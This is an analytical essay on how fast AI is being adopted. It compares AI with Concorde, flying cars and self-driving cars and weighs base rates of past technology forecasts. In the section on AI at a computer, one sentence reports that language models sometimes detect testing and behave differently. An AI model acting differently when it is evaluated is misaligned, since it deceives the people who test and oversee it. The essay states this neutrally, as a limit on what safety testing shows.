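| American employees who use AI at work (Gallup) | 53% at least a few times a year, 16% daily | Hours of use, and agents that run without an employee |
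| Companies reporting any effect on operating profit (McKinsey) | 37%, with no growth | The size of the effect, and savings passed on to customers |
| Annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI | $81 billion in October and $50 billion in November | Free use, and growth in use that falling prices conceal |

Many employees use AI at work, but fewer than a third of them use it daily. A larger share of employees than of businesses report using AI, partly because large companies employ so many people and partly because some employees use it without waiting for their employer to adopt it.

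McKinsey's flat 37% is the easiest of these figures to misread, because a technology can be very useful without raising its users' profits. If every accounting firm learns to do an audit in half the time, clients will soon expect lower fees. Audits will be much cheaper, but the firms' profits may end up where they began. Profits may also stay flat because the technology isn't useful, or because rivals use it only to outdo each other, like lawyers who send each other longer and longer documents. The survey doesn't show which of these explanations applies.

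Revenue is better evidence, since people rarely pay for something they don't want. Together the two companies take in about $131 billion a year, roughly 0.1% of the world's economic output. Their revenue has grown very fast from almost nothing four years ago, but it is still very small for a technology that might one day do most cognitive work. Some of it comes from start-ups spending their investors' money. But revenue doesn't change if prices halve and use doubles, so OpenAI's customers may have used its models much more in the autumn even though its revenue was flat.

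The substitute test helps explain why an office worker might hardly use AI. A basic subscription costs about $20 a month, less than an hour's pay in many jobs, so the reason can't be the price, $P$. Either AI adds little to what the worker can do with a search engine and a helpful colleague, or switching is a lot of trouble.

A new AI model also has to compete with last year's model, which is often its best substitute. In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, pointed out that almost a year after the release of ChatGPT's more capable "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users had used them on any given day. Most people had questions that the ordinary model answered well enough. Strong demand for AI therefore doesn't guarantee strong demand for better AI, which developers need to sell to pay for the next model.

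### "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics

Narayanan and Kapoor have the best-known explanation of why use stays shallow. They describe four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. In adoption, individuals and firms decide whether to use the products, and in diffusion, organisations, professions and laws adapt to them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Better methods can arrive in months, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades, as it did with electricity.

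Their examples come mostly from work where mistakes are costly. They surveyed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting the doctor's diagnosis. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt new tools slowly.

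Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten. An AI system can read a company's manuals, but not the understanding between two managers about which rules matter. Narayanan and Kapoor expect products to acquire such knowledge through use, sector by sector and sometimes firm by firm, which limits how much a better model can speed up the process.

They are particularly critical of statistics about rapid adoption, arguing that "deployment is not diffusion". ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months but, by their account, took about another year to reach 200 million. Most of the early users were curious people trying something they had heard about. Doctors' use of AI is less impressive when the transcription of dictated notes is excluded. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

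The comparison with personal computers is less convincing. 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and their owners used them for more hours, so AI may have spread more slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay from 2026, objects that the right comparison is with search engines, social media and smartphones, which spread within years. It adds that surveys of adults leave out the AI that companies build into their own software, and probably miss the heaviest users. Both objections seem right, but neither shows that AI has already changed how most organisations work.

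The critic's deeper objection is to using electricity as the model for AI. Every earlier general-purpose technology helped people act on their own ideas, the critic argues, while AI can do some of the thinking itself. Slow adoption would then reflect how institutions work, and would be a poor guide to how much AI will eventually change. The essay concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an objection posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is an odd word for AI if it will be able to substitute for people in much of their work within a few decades.

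Part of this dispute is about $T$. Factory owners had to work out for themselves how to rearrange a factory around electric motors. A sufficiently capable AI could do some of the reorganising needed to adopt it, such as reading the old records, writing the connecting software and training the staff. That would make diffusion faster than with any earlier technology. AI would not help much where the obstacle is liability, a professional licence or the need for a dozen organisations to change at once. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone knows the drawbacks of keeping it.

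Advanced AI would change the other side of the formula too, because it would substitute for a paid employee. If a person costs $30 an hour and an AI could do the same work for $3, an employer would gain $54,000 a year on each full-time job. Switching would have to be very difficult to outweigh that gain for long. Some customers would still insist on a person. The economist Alex Imas, whom *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites, expects a growing share of spending to go on things whose value depends on the human who provides them. But few people care whether a human does work such as reconciling their employer's invoices.

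Others think the present pattern needs no special explanation. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), a talk to historians, described the spread of AI so far as completely ordinary. In this account, people experiment because of the hype, early adopters show the rest what is possible, and everyone keeps what proves useful and sets the rest aside. The talk also accepted that AI tools have already proved useful for historical research. Its claim is that demand grows only as fast as people learn, not that demand is weak.

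Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their position slightly. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. They said they rarely discussed it because it would not remove the obstacles outside the laboratory, though they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved it. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace of social transformation.

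That combination fits the evidence better than either extreme. Adoption by a quarter of businesses and 16% of employees, four years after ChatGPT, does look like that of a technology that needs a long time to spread through ordinary organisations. But the revenue and the speed at which programmers have changed how they work look unusual. Programming suits AI unusually well because the work is already digital and programs can be tested, so it may be a poor guide to how AI will spread in nursing or law. "Decades" seems plausible for hospitals and courts but already looks wrong for software.

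### Laboratories as their own customers

The Picturephone needed outside customers from the start, because AT&T could not use it to design a better Picturephone. AI developers can use AI to develop better AI, so they would still have a reason to improve it even if the rest of the economy adopted it slowly.

Changing how people work is also unusually easy inside a laboratory. The people who build the agents sit near the people who use them, and the work already consists of code and text. A failed experiment wastes some computing time, whereas a failed sepsis detector can kill a patient. Most of the speed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe lie outside the laboratory, so by their argument these limits should slow the use of AI inside it much less.

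Figures from OpenAI, reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, support this. Its agents now complete nearly half of its two- to four-hour research tasks unaided. The median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users about $23,000. By contrast, 84% of American employees don't use AI daily.

Such spending is easy to justify if the agents work well. Suppose a researcher costs the company $4,000 a day in salary, shares and office space. Adding $2,400 of AI raises the cost to $6,400, so the AI pays for itself if the researcher gets at least 60% more done. OpenAI's true cost is probably well below its list price. If it were half, a 30% gain would be enough.

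The laboratory's demand for its own product has limits, though. Kapoor and colleagues asked leading agents to carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The researchers think the performance gap between tasks with a checkable answer and tasks without one is growing. OpenAI's agents also perform unevenly across different kinds of task. So laboratories want these agents as very productive assistants, but can't yet use them to replace the people who decide what to try.

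Laboratories might also need outside users to learn from. *Lab vs. Life* considers what would follow if nobody could develop human-level AI in isolation from the real world. If a model can learn a profession's unwritten knowledge only by working in it, slow adoption would also slow development. This seems likely to matter for medicine or management, but it matters much less for AI research, because that field's unwritten knowledge is already in the laboratory.

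A laboratory earns nothing from using its own models, however, so customers or investors have to pay for it. The agents themselves are affordable. At $2,400 a day each, a thousand researchers would use about $600 million a year, a little over 1% of OpenAI's revenue. The experiments those researchers run cost far more, and so do the chips and data centres. Anthropic's customers could cover a good part of this, since its revenue now exceeds its computing costs, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. OpenAI still depends on investors, who are willing to wait because they expect much larger sales.

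A company with another source of profit can wait longer for demand. AT&T paid for the Picturephone out of telephone bills, and Meta pays for virtual reality out of advertising, which brought in most of its $64.6 billion of revenue last quarter (Meta, 2026). But even Meta has less to spare than it used to. Its capital spending that quarter, largely on data centres, was $34.9 billion, about $2 billion more than the cash its operations generated, and it plans to cut losses at Reality Labs, its virtual reality division, next year. If outside demand for AI stayed weak, development would probably shift towards companies like Meta and Google that can finance it from older businesses, and continue at whatever pace their shareholders tolerated.

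## Several barriers at once: supersonic airliners, flying cars and self-driving cars

Supersonic airliners, flying cars and self-driving cars each faced several barriers at once, and people still disagree about which barriers mattered most. A barrier was binding if removing it alone would have been enough for the technology to succeed. Supersonic airliners are the easiest case to judge, because airlines dropped them on known dates and sometimes gave their reasons.

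### Concorde's sales and its drag

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, an airliner that flew at twice the speed of sound. *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft*, a 1980 study for the US Congress, lists sales estimates for it ranging from 100 to 500 aircraft. Forecasts for a larger American rival rose from 25–125 aircraft to more than 800. When Concorde first flew in 1969, 16 airlines held options on 74 of them. Only 14 Concordes entered service, seven with Air France and seven with British Airways, both then state-owned.

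Concorde's basic problem was drag. In level flight an aircraft's lift equals its weight $W$, and its thrust equals its drag, so

$$\text{thrust} = \frac{W}{L/D}$$

where $L/D$ is the ratio of lift to drag. Long-range subsonic jets typically have a ratio of 15 to 18, according to *Aerodynamic Drag in Cruising Flight*. Concorde's was about 7.5, partly because flying faster than sound creates shock waves, which add drag. A Concorde weighing 150 tonnes therefore needed 20 tonnes of thrust, while a subsonic jet of the same weight needs about 9.

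Concorde's engines were very efficient at that speed, which made up for some of the drag. But about 95 of the aircraft's 185 tonnes at take-off were still fuel, and it had to burn more fuel to carry that weight. Only about 10 tonnes were passengers and luggage. A full Concorde flew 15.8 passenger-miles on a gallon of fuel, compared with 46.4 for a full Boeing 747.

### If only one thing had changed

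Most of Concorde's American customers had dropped out before either of the events people often blame for its failure. In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying supersonically over land, because their shock waves reach the ground as a loud bang, the sonic boom. The price of oil soared later that year.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1972 | United gives up its Concorde options |
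| 31 January 1973 | Pan Am and TWA give up theirs |
| February 1973 | American, Eastern and Braniff follow |
| 27 March 1973 | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopts the overland ban |
| October 1973 | The oil crisis begins |

These dates don't quite rule out the ban as a cause, because airlines had expected it for years. But AFP's *Les États-Unis interdisent le survol de leur territoire par des avions civils* (1973) reported that the expected ban had not influenced Pan Am or TWA, which planned to fly Concorde across the Atlantic. The ban may have mattered more to United and American, whose routes were mostly domestic.

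Even without the ban on supersonic flight over land, the manufacturers would have sold far too few Concordes. Planners of the American rival cut their trip forecasts by about a third when they ruled out such flights. If the ban reduced Concorde sales by the same share, lifting it would have raised them from 14 to 21. The manufacturers needed at least 150 sales to break even, according to Time's *Pan Am's Concorde Retreat*.

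The Soviet Union allowed supersonic flight over land, but its own supersonic airliner still failed. The Tupolev Tu-144 began carrying passengers between Moscow and Alma-Ata, in what is now Kazakhstan, in November 1977. The service ended after about seven months and 55 flights. The Tu-144 was less reliable than Concorde and used even more fuel, so the comparison is imperfect.

Cheap oil would not have been enough either. On a return trip between New York and Paris, a full Concorde used about 300 gallons more per passenger than a full 747. At the early 1973 price of roughly 12 cents a gallon, that cost $36. Pan Am expected to charge up to 20% more than the first-class fare of $888, a surcharge of about $178, so the extra fuel explained only a fifth of it. By 1980 fuel cost around 90 cents a gallon, and the same 300 gallons cost $270. The oil crisis therefore probably ended any chance that the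 airlines would come back, but it doesn't explain why they left. (Pan Am's planners did expect fuel to become more expensive, so fear of high prices played some part.)

The price of the aircraft was a bigger problem in 1973. Time reported that Concorde's makers were asking $46 million for an aircraft with 108 to 128 seats, while a 747 with 375 seats cost $25 million. Concorde therefore cost nearly six times as much per seat. Since it could make almost twice as many trips, it cost about three times as much for the same amount of travel.

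British Airways later showed that a cheaper Concorde could have made an operating profit. It had obtained its aircraft for very little, and from the 1980s it made an operating profit on them, mainly between London and New York. People were willing to pay high fares to save about three hours each way, but only enough of them to fill a few aircraft on one very busy route. In the early years, Concorde filled slightly under half its seats overall and about 70% over the North Atlantic, according to *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft*. Boom Supersonic, which is designing a smaller supersonic airliner, says in *Supersonic's legacy and future* that much of the time only one seat in four had a paying passenger.

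Drag comes closest to being the binding barrier, though no government could have removed it. With the lift-to-drag ratio of a subsonic jet, Concorde would have needed perhaps half as much fuel, and its designers could have used much of the saved weight for seats. Each seat would have cost less to build and fuel, and tickets would have been cheaper. Concorde might then have sold in the hundreds for ocean routes, even with the ban on supersonic flight over land.

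### A bigger aircraft and a louder boom

*The Supersonic Transport*, a history of the American rival programme, describes several linked problems. President Kennedy's 1963 proposal called for an aircraft of 350,000 pounds whose sonic boom would raise air pressure by no more than 1.5 pounds per square foot (psf) in cruise. Boeing's design had wings that pivoted in flight, but the machinery for moving them proved too heavy. The FAA then chose a much larger aircraft, hoping to make it profitable. The design grew to 750,000 pounds, and its expected boom rose to 2 psf in cruise and 3.5 psf during acceleration.

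People already disliked weaker booms. In 1964 the FAA exposed Oklahoma City to eight booms a day, averaging 1.3 psf, for five months. Residents filed more than 15,000 complaints, and only 73% of those polled thought they could learn to live with the noise. So in improving the aircraft's economics, the FAA had made it less likely to be allowed to fly over land, where many of its customers were supposed to be. Congress had spent nearly $1 billion on the programme by the time it ended it in 1971, two years before the ban.

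### Lifting the ban after fifty years

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the overland ban, and a year later the agency proposed a rule to replace it. Operators would have to show that the boom at ground level does not exceed 0.11 psf, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). That is less than a tenth of the average boom in Oklahoma City. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) reports that the FAA took comments until 17 August and that Trump's order requires final noise standards by June 2027.

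The 1973 rule already made an exception for flights that caused no measurable boom on the ground, so the proposed repeal is a smaller change than it sounds. The main difference is that airlines could meet a general standard instead of asking for permission for each operation, according to the Department of Transportation.

Pilots can already fly slightly faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air at cruising height, so a shock wave bends upwards as it descends. In still air it never arrives if the aircraft's Mach number, its speed as a multiple of the local speed of sound, satisfies

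$$M < \frac{a_{\text{ground}}}{a_{\text{cruise}}} \approx \frac{340}{295} \approx 1.15$$

where the two values of $a$ are the speeds of sound in metres per second. An ordinary jet cruises at about Mach 0.85, so this would save a little over an hour between New York and Los Angeles. Flying much faster would need an aircraft with a softer boom. NASA is testing one, the experimental X-59, which AIN's *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (2026) shows on a test flight in March.

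The order has not yet produced an airliner. In 2019 Boom Supersonic hoped to have its 55-seat Overture in service by 2025 and eventually to sell up to 2,000, according to ICCT (2019), a report from an environmental research group. Boom now aims for about 2029. Rolls-Royce stopped working on an engine for the Overture in 2022, so Boom is developing its own. In December 2025 the company said it would also sell a version of the engine to generate electricity for AI data centres, partly to pay for the aircraft.

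Overture would also burn a lot of fuel, as Concorde did. ICCT (2018) estimated that a new supersonic airliner would burn five to seven times as much fuel per passenger as a subsonic one. Boom Supersonic objects that such studies compare business-class seats on supersonic aircraft with a mix of seats on subsonic aircraft that includes economy. The objection is fair, because business-class seats take up much more room, but a scientific group at the United Nations aviation agency, ICAO, still expects supersonic airliners to emit more than three times as much carbon dioxide per passenger-kilometre as subsonic ones.

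This is only a partial test of how much the ban mattered, since developing an airliner takes about a decade. If Overture sells in the hundreds once overland flight is legal, the ban mattered more than the events of 1973 suggest. So far, removing the legal barrier has mostly drawn attention to the missing engine and the cost of fuel.

### Flying cars

There is less evidence about flying cars, because hardly anyone has ever had one to sell. The American engineer Moulton Taylor flew his Aerocar, a small car with detachable wings, in 1949 and won government approval for it in 1956, but he built only a handful.

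J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, makes the best-known case against regulation and lawsuits in *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018). He argues that flying cars were technically possible decades ago and that private flying was growing towards a mass market until regulators and courts stopped it. American manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 private and business aircraft in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Crash victims could sue a manufacturer over an aircraft it had built decades earlier, and insurance costs raised the price of every new one. Cessna stopped making small piston-engined aircraft in 1986. Hall also points out that American energy use per person stopped growing in the 1970s, and that the predicted technologies that never arrived tended to need a lot of energy.

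Congress tested part of this argument in 1994, when it barred most lawsuits over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna started building small aircraft again, and by the mid-2000s American deliveries had risen to around 3,000 a year. So Hall is right that liability had been holding manufacturers back. But deliveries were still less than a fifth of their peak, so lawsuits over old aircraft can't explain most of the fall. Countries where people sue less didn't get flying cars either, though this is weaker evidence because American companies dominated the industry.

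Physics makes a flying car expensive to run and loud. A vehicle that takes off vertically stays up by pushing air downwards, and the least power it needs to hover is

$$P = \sqrt{\frac{W^3}{2\rho A}}$$

where $W$ is its weight, $\rho$ is the density of air and $A$ is the area its fans or rotors sweep. A one-tonne vehicle with a helicopter's 10-metre rotor needs about 70 kilowatts. If its fans have to fit within the length and width of a car, with an area of 8 square metres, it needs about 220. A car on a motorway uses roughly 20. Small fans also have to push the air faster, which makes more noise. With wings instead, the vehicle needs much less power but also needs a runway, so its owner can't take off from the drive.

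Flying is also harder and more dangerous than driving. American private and business flying has about one fatal accident per 100,000 hours, roughly 30 times the rate of deaths per hour of driving. An American private pilot needs at least 40 hours of training, and more to fly in cloud. Regulators could reduce these requirements, but people would still die flying in weather they weren't prepared for.

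Lawsuits may well have been a binding barrier to building more small aeroplanes around 1990, but probably not to flying cars. Even without lawsuits, neighbours would have objected to the noise and most buyers would have been unable to fly safely. Hall's argument would be stronger for a vehicle that flew itself, but nobody could build a reliable one in 1978.

The companies closest to producing a flying car are building aircraft that can't be driven on roads. Joby Aviation and Archer, both American, are developing electric air taxis that take off vertically and carry a pilot and four passengers. Electric motors make it practical to use several propellers, so the aircraft can fly safely if one fails, and they are much quieter than helicopters. But batteries hold only about a fiftieth as much energy per kilogram as jet fuel, so trips have to be short.

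Joby had planned to carry passengers in 2024, but at the start of 2026 neither Joby nor Archer had a type certificate, the FAA's approval of an aircraft's design. The FAA caused some of this delay by changing the category for air taxis in 2022 and not publishing its rules for training pilots and operating the aircraft until October 2024. China's regulator moved faster, certifying EHang's pilotless two-seat EH216-S in October 2023 and approving the first commercial operators in March 2025. These operators began with short sightseeing flights, which suggests that range and cost will limit air taxis even where officials are helpful. Two German companies, Lilium and Volocopter, became insolvent in late 2024 before finishing certification.

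### Self-driving cars and rare situations

Self-driving cars are the nearest precedent within AI, and two forecasts about them were badly wrong. In 2016 Ford said that by 2021 it would have cars without steering wheels carrying paying passengers. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

The main barrier to self-driving cars was development rather than regulation, because the technology was not yet good enough. Arizona welcomed the cars from 2015 and asked little of the companies that tested them. If rules had been the main barrier, robotaxis should have filled Phoenix by 2020. Instead, Waymo, a sister company of Google, was offering the public driverless rides in only part of the area's suburbs.

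Most driving is routine, but a self-driving car also has to deal with many kinds of rare situations. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, and each occurs once in 10 million miles. A car will then meet one of them every 1,000 miles on average, but engineers may have to drive 10 million miles to see any particular kind once. Fixing 1,000 of these kinds would remove only a tenth of the problem.

One such situation led to the first pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Uber's engineers hadn't designed the software to allow for pedestrians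 away from a crossing. The employee who was supposed to take over in an emergency had been looking at a phone.

### 275 million miles without a death

Even a safe car is hard to prove safe, because human drivers seldom kill anyone on a given mile. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how much test driving the proof would take. If a car has a probability $F$ of causing a death in any one mile, the probability that it drives $n$ miles without a death is $(1-F)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than $F$, testers need this probability to be 5% or less, which requires

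$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3}{F}$$

In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so $F = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ and $n$ is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015, less than 0.5% of that distance.

This calculation assumes that nobody dies during the test, which would show only that the car is no worse than human drivers. If the car is 20% safer, proving that it is safer would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years with the same fleet. That allows a 5% chance of wrongly declaring an equally dangerous car safer and a 20% chance of missing a real improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not "drive their way to safety" and would also need simulations, small public trials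 and rules that change as evidence arrives.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list in December 2025, objects that the calculation ignores everything known about a car before it reaches the road. Suppose that after laboratory tests, engineers are 90% sure that a car is ten times as safe as human drivers, and think there's a 10% chance that it is three times as dangerous. The dangerous version would get through 50 million miles without a death about 20% of the time, and the safe one 95% of the time. If the car drives that far without a death, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10% to about 2%. The test covers less than a fifth of the 275 million miles, but the result depends on whether the engineers had good reason to be 90% sure.

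The burden is also heavier because developers keep changing the software, while the calculation treats the car as the same throughout the test. Miles driven with last year's version are useful evidence about this year's, but they don't rule out a new fault introduced by an update.

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so companies can measure them much sooner. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a rate no higher than that. The same 100 cars could drive that distance in two months.

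### Cruise and Waymo

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually the safe thing to do after a collision, but here it made her injuries worse.

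California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because, officials said, the company hadn't disclosed the dragging at first. Cruise took its whole fleet off the road because every car ran the same software. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion. The technical fault had led to legal and then financial problems, which Cruise's poor handling made much worse.

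Waymo expanded during the same period, and by September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's researchers report about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and about 80% fewer crashes with any injury. The company did the analysis itself, and its cars had mostly avoided motorways and snow, but these limitations don't easily explain such a large difference.

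The record on deaths is much less certain. At the 2013 death rate for human drivers, we would expect about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 25% chance of having none. Deaths alone therefore can't yet show that Waymo's cars are safer, ten years after Kalra and Paddock pointed out the problem. Regulators and passengers have accepted the injury figures instead.

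In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas and planned to open in about 20 more cities, including London and Tokyo. Uber arranges several hundred times as many trips. Before opening in each new city, Waymo has to map the streets, test its cars there and set up depots.

Rare situations still cause trouble for self-driving cars. In December 2025, a power cut darkened hundreds of traffic lights across San Francisco in one evening. Waymo's cars were programmed to treat each dark junction as a four-way stop, but some requested confirmation from remote staff. Waymo had planned for a single broken light but not for an outage this large, and so many requests arrived at once that cars were left waiting in the road.

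In some places, law has replaced technology as the barrier holding back self-driving cars. Cars that work in San Francisco could probably work in much of New York State, but in February 2026 the state's governor withdrew a plan to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City because it lacked support. The state's restrictions would have made little difference in 2018, when the cars weren't ready.

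### Why lifting one barrier exposes the next

A technology often has to wait for several things that people are working on at the same time, such as an engine, a permit and a factory. If they would be ready at times $T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n$, the technology arrives at

$$T = \max(T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n)$$

When a technology faces several barriers at once, clearing the slowest one sooner helps only until the next slowest sets the date. If an aircraft's permit would come in 2035 and its engine in 2032, removing the need for a permit gains only three years. This is roughly what happened when overland supersonic flight looked likely to become legal but Boom still had no finished engine for its airliner.

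Barriers can also make one another worse. A robotaxi company needs to drive many miles to prove that its cars are safe, and to do that quickly it needs permission to put many cars on the road. Driving continuously, 100 cars would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, while 4,000 would take less than four months. Limiting a fleet because there is too little evidence that it is safe therefore slows the collection of that evidence.

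The same loop can run in the other direction. As Waymo's injury record improved, more cities allowed its cars, which then collected more evidence there. This may be why self-driving cars seemed stuck for years and then spread fairly quickly. An observer in 2020 could easily have mistaken the slow early part of this process for a permanent stall.

Such loops are a weakness of testing barriers one at a time, because removing one may weaken the others. Without the ban, Concorde's makers would have built more aircraft and might have built them more cheaply. But building 21 instead of 14 would have lowered the unit cost by only about 12%, even with a learning rate of 20%. That is too little to change the conclusion about Concorde, but the effect could matter a great deal for a technology with faster learning.

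### What carries over to AI on a computer

Showing that an AI system rarely makes serious mistakes takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that an agent makes a disastrous mistake in no more than one task in 10,000, testers need it to complete about 30,000 tasks without one. A laboratory could run that many overnight if a program could check the results. If an expert had to spend an hour checking each one, the work would take 15 people about a year. No practical number of trials is enough to show that a mistake happens less than once in a billion tasks.

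Language models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, whereas a Waymo car drives the same way whether or not anyone is studying it. Successful trials are therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in actual use.

Rare situations will cause problems for office software as well as cars. An agent that pays invoices may handle thousands of ordinary ones, then struggle with a corrected bill in another currency from a supplier that has merged and changed its name. Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistake, whereas human clerks make different ones. A bad update could cause errors in every copy at once, as a fault in Cruise's software affected its whole fleet.

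But an agent at a computer can usually stop when it is unsure, for example by leaving an invoice for a person to look at in the morning. A self-driving car that is unsure what to do at 40 miles an hour has to decide within a second or two, and even standing still may block an ambulance. Employers can also have someone approve an agent's work before it takes effect, and can often undo mistakes afterwards, so an agent can be useful at a much lower level of reliability than a robotaxi needs.

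Most work on a computer also needs no permit, and a developer can release a new model in a hundred countries on the same day without building local depots. AI should therefore spread faster than robotaxis in work such as programming and translation. Medicine, auditing and the control of power grids are more like driving, because mistakes can be irreversible. In those fields AI may well arrive as robotaxis did, one place at a time and years after it first performs well in tests.

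Self-driving cars are a particularly poor guide to AI research inside a laboratory. Their developers had to test on public roads to find out what the cars did wrong, which exposed strangers to some of the risk, whereas an AI company can experiment on its own computers. The burden of proof that held back robotaxis would delay selling a dangerous AI system much more than building one.

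## What past failures imply about the chance that AI stalls

Experts and companies have been wrong about so many technologies that someone who knew nothing else about AI might expect it to stall too. That reasoning relies on a base rate, which is how often something happened in a set of similar past cases (the reference class). Old forecasts give only a rough base rate, and it varies greatly depending on which cases are included.

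### How often old forecasts came true

*The Year 2000*, published by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener in 1967, lists 100 innovations as "very likely" in the last third of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" (method as described in Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% were. Cheap worldwide communication and the use of computers throughout business received the best ratings. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst.

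Kahn and Wiener expected to do much better, writing that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser therefore calls them hugely overconfident. A futurist who was surprised by the low score regraded all 100 forecasts for the blog Hinesight and got a similar result.

Other lists of predictions have been no more accurate. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of a set of American predictions had come true or were on their way to doing so. Technical experts' predictions were hardly more accurate than anyone else's. Predictions that things would stay the same failed about as often as predictions of change.

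Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, used a stricter test. The gap between the predicted and actual dates could be at most 30% of the forecast's time span, so a 1967 forecast for 2000 passed only if the event came between about 1990 and 2010. Of the technology forecasts that Mullins could check, 37% passed. The pass rate was almost the same for Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, but under 20% for a 1964 study from the research organisation RAND that relied mainly on expert opinion.

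The boldest forecasters have the worst records. In 1999 the American inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions about 2019, and 34 volunteers later graded 105 of them. According to Slashdot, the volunteers judged 12% true, 12% "weakly true" and 52% false. Many of the false ones concerned virtual reality.

A missed forecast is not always a stall, because a forecast fails Mullins's test whether the technology came fifteen years late or fifteen years early. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that forecasters gave dates that were too early about as often as too late, and Mullins found the same. But that comparison leaves out events that have never happened, such as human hibernation, because nobody can calculate how late an event is until it happens. The forecasts that never came true all gave dates that were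 too early.

### Why the rate is unreliable

The choice of cases can produce almost any failure rate. A list of fusion, the Space Shuttle, the Picturephone and Concorde has a failure rate near 100%, because people compile such lists from technologies that disappointed them. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, notes that most arguments about long-range forecasting are similarly selective, with writers picking a few impressive hits if they think it is possible or a few embarrassing misses if they think it is hopeless.

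Which past forecasts people cite depends partly on which ones they remember. Suppose 45 of 100 forecasts come true, and people later remember 60% of the failures but only 20% of the successes, because hardly anyone still thinks of satellite television as a forecast. They will remember 33 failures and 9 successes, and conclude that forecasters are right 21% of the time.

Vague wording gives the scorer a lot of freedom. One 1964 forecast was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". This was in effect a forecast about AI, but Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. Kurzweil's supporters have claimed that 86% of a list of 147 of his predictions came true, while Dan Luu, a programmer who checked the same list, put the figure at 7%.

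Hit rates also depend on how difficult the forecasts were. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, largely because Caplan bet against other people's wild predictions. Kahn and Wiener's 45% might be good or bad, since nobody asked other informed people in 1967 to judge the same 100 innovations. The lists support only the claim that ambitious technology forecasts have failed at least half the time, and very bold ones much more often.

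### Sorting the cases by cause

Forecasts about computers have been more accurate than those about other technologies. In Albright's scoring, about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, while no other field did better than 50%. Kay (1998) writes in *The future is not what it used to be* that someone in 1966 who projected the past pace of change would have expected too much progress in almost every field, with electronics the exception. Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than others, though they couldn't explain why.

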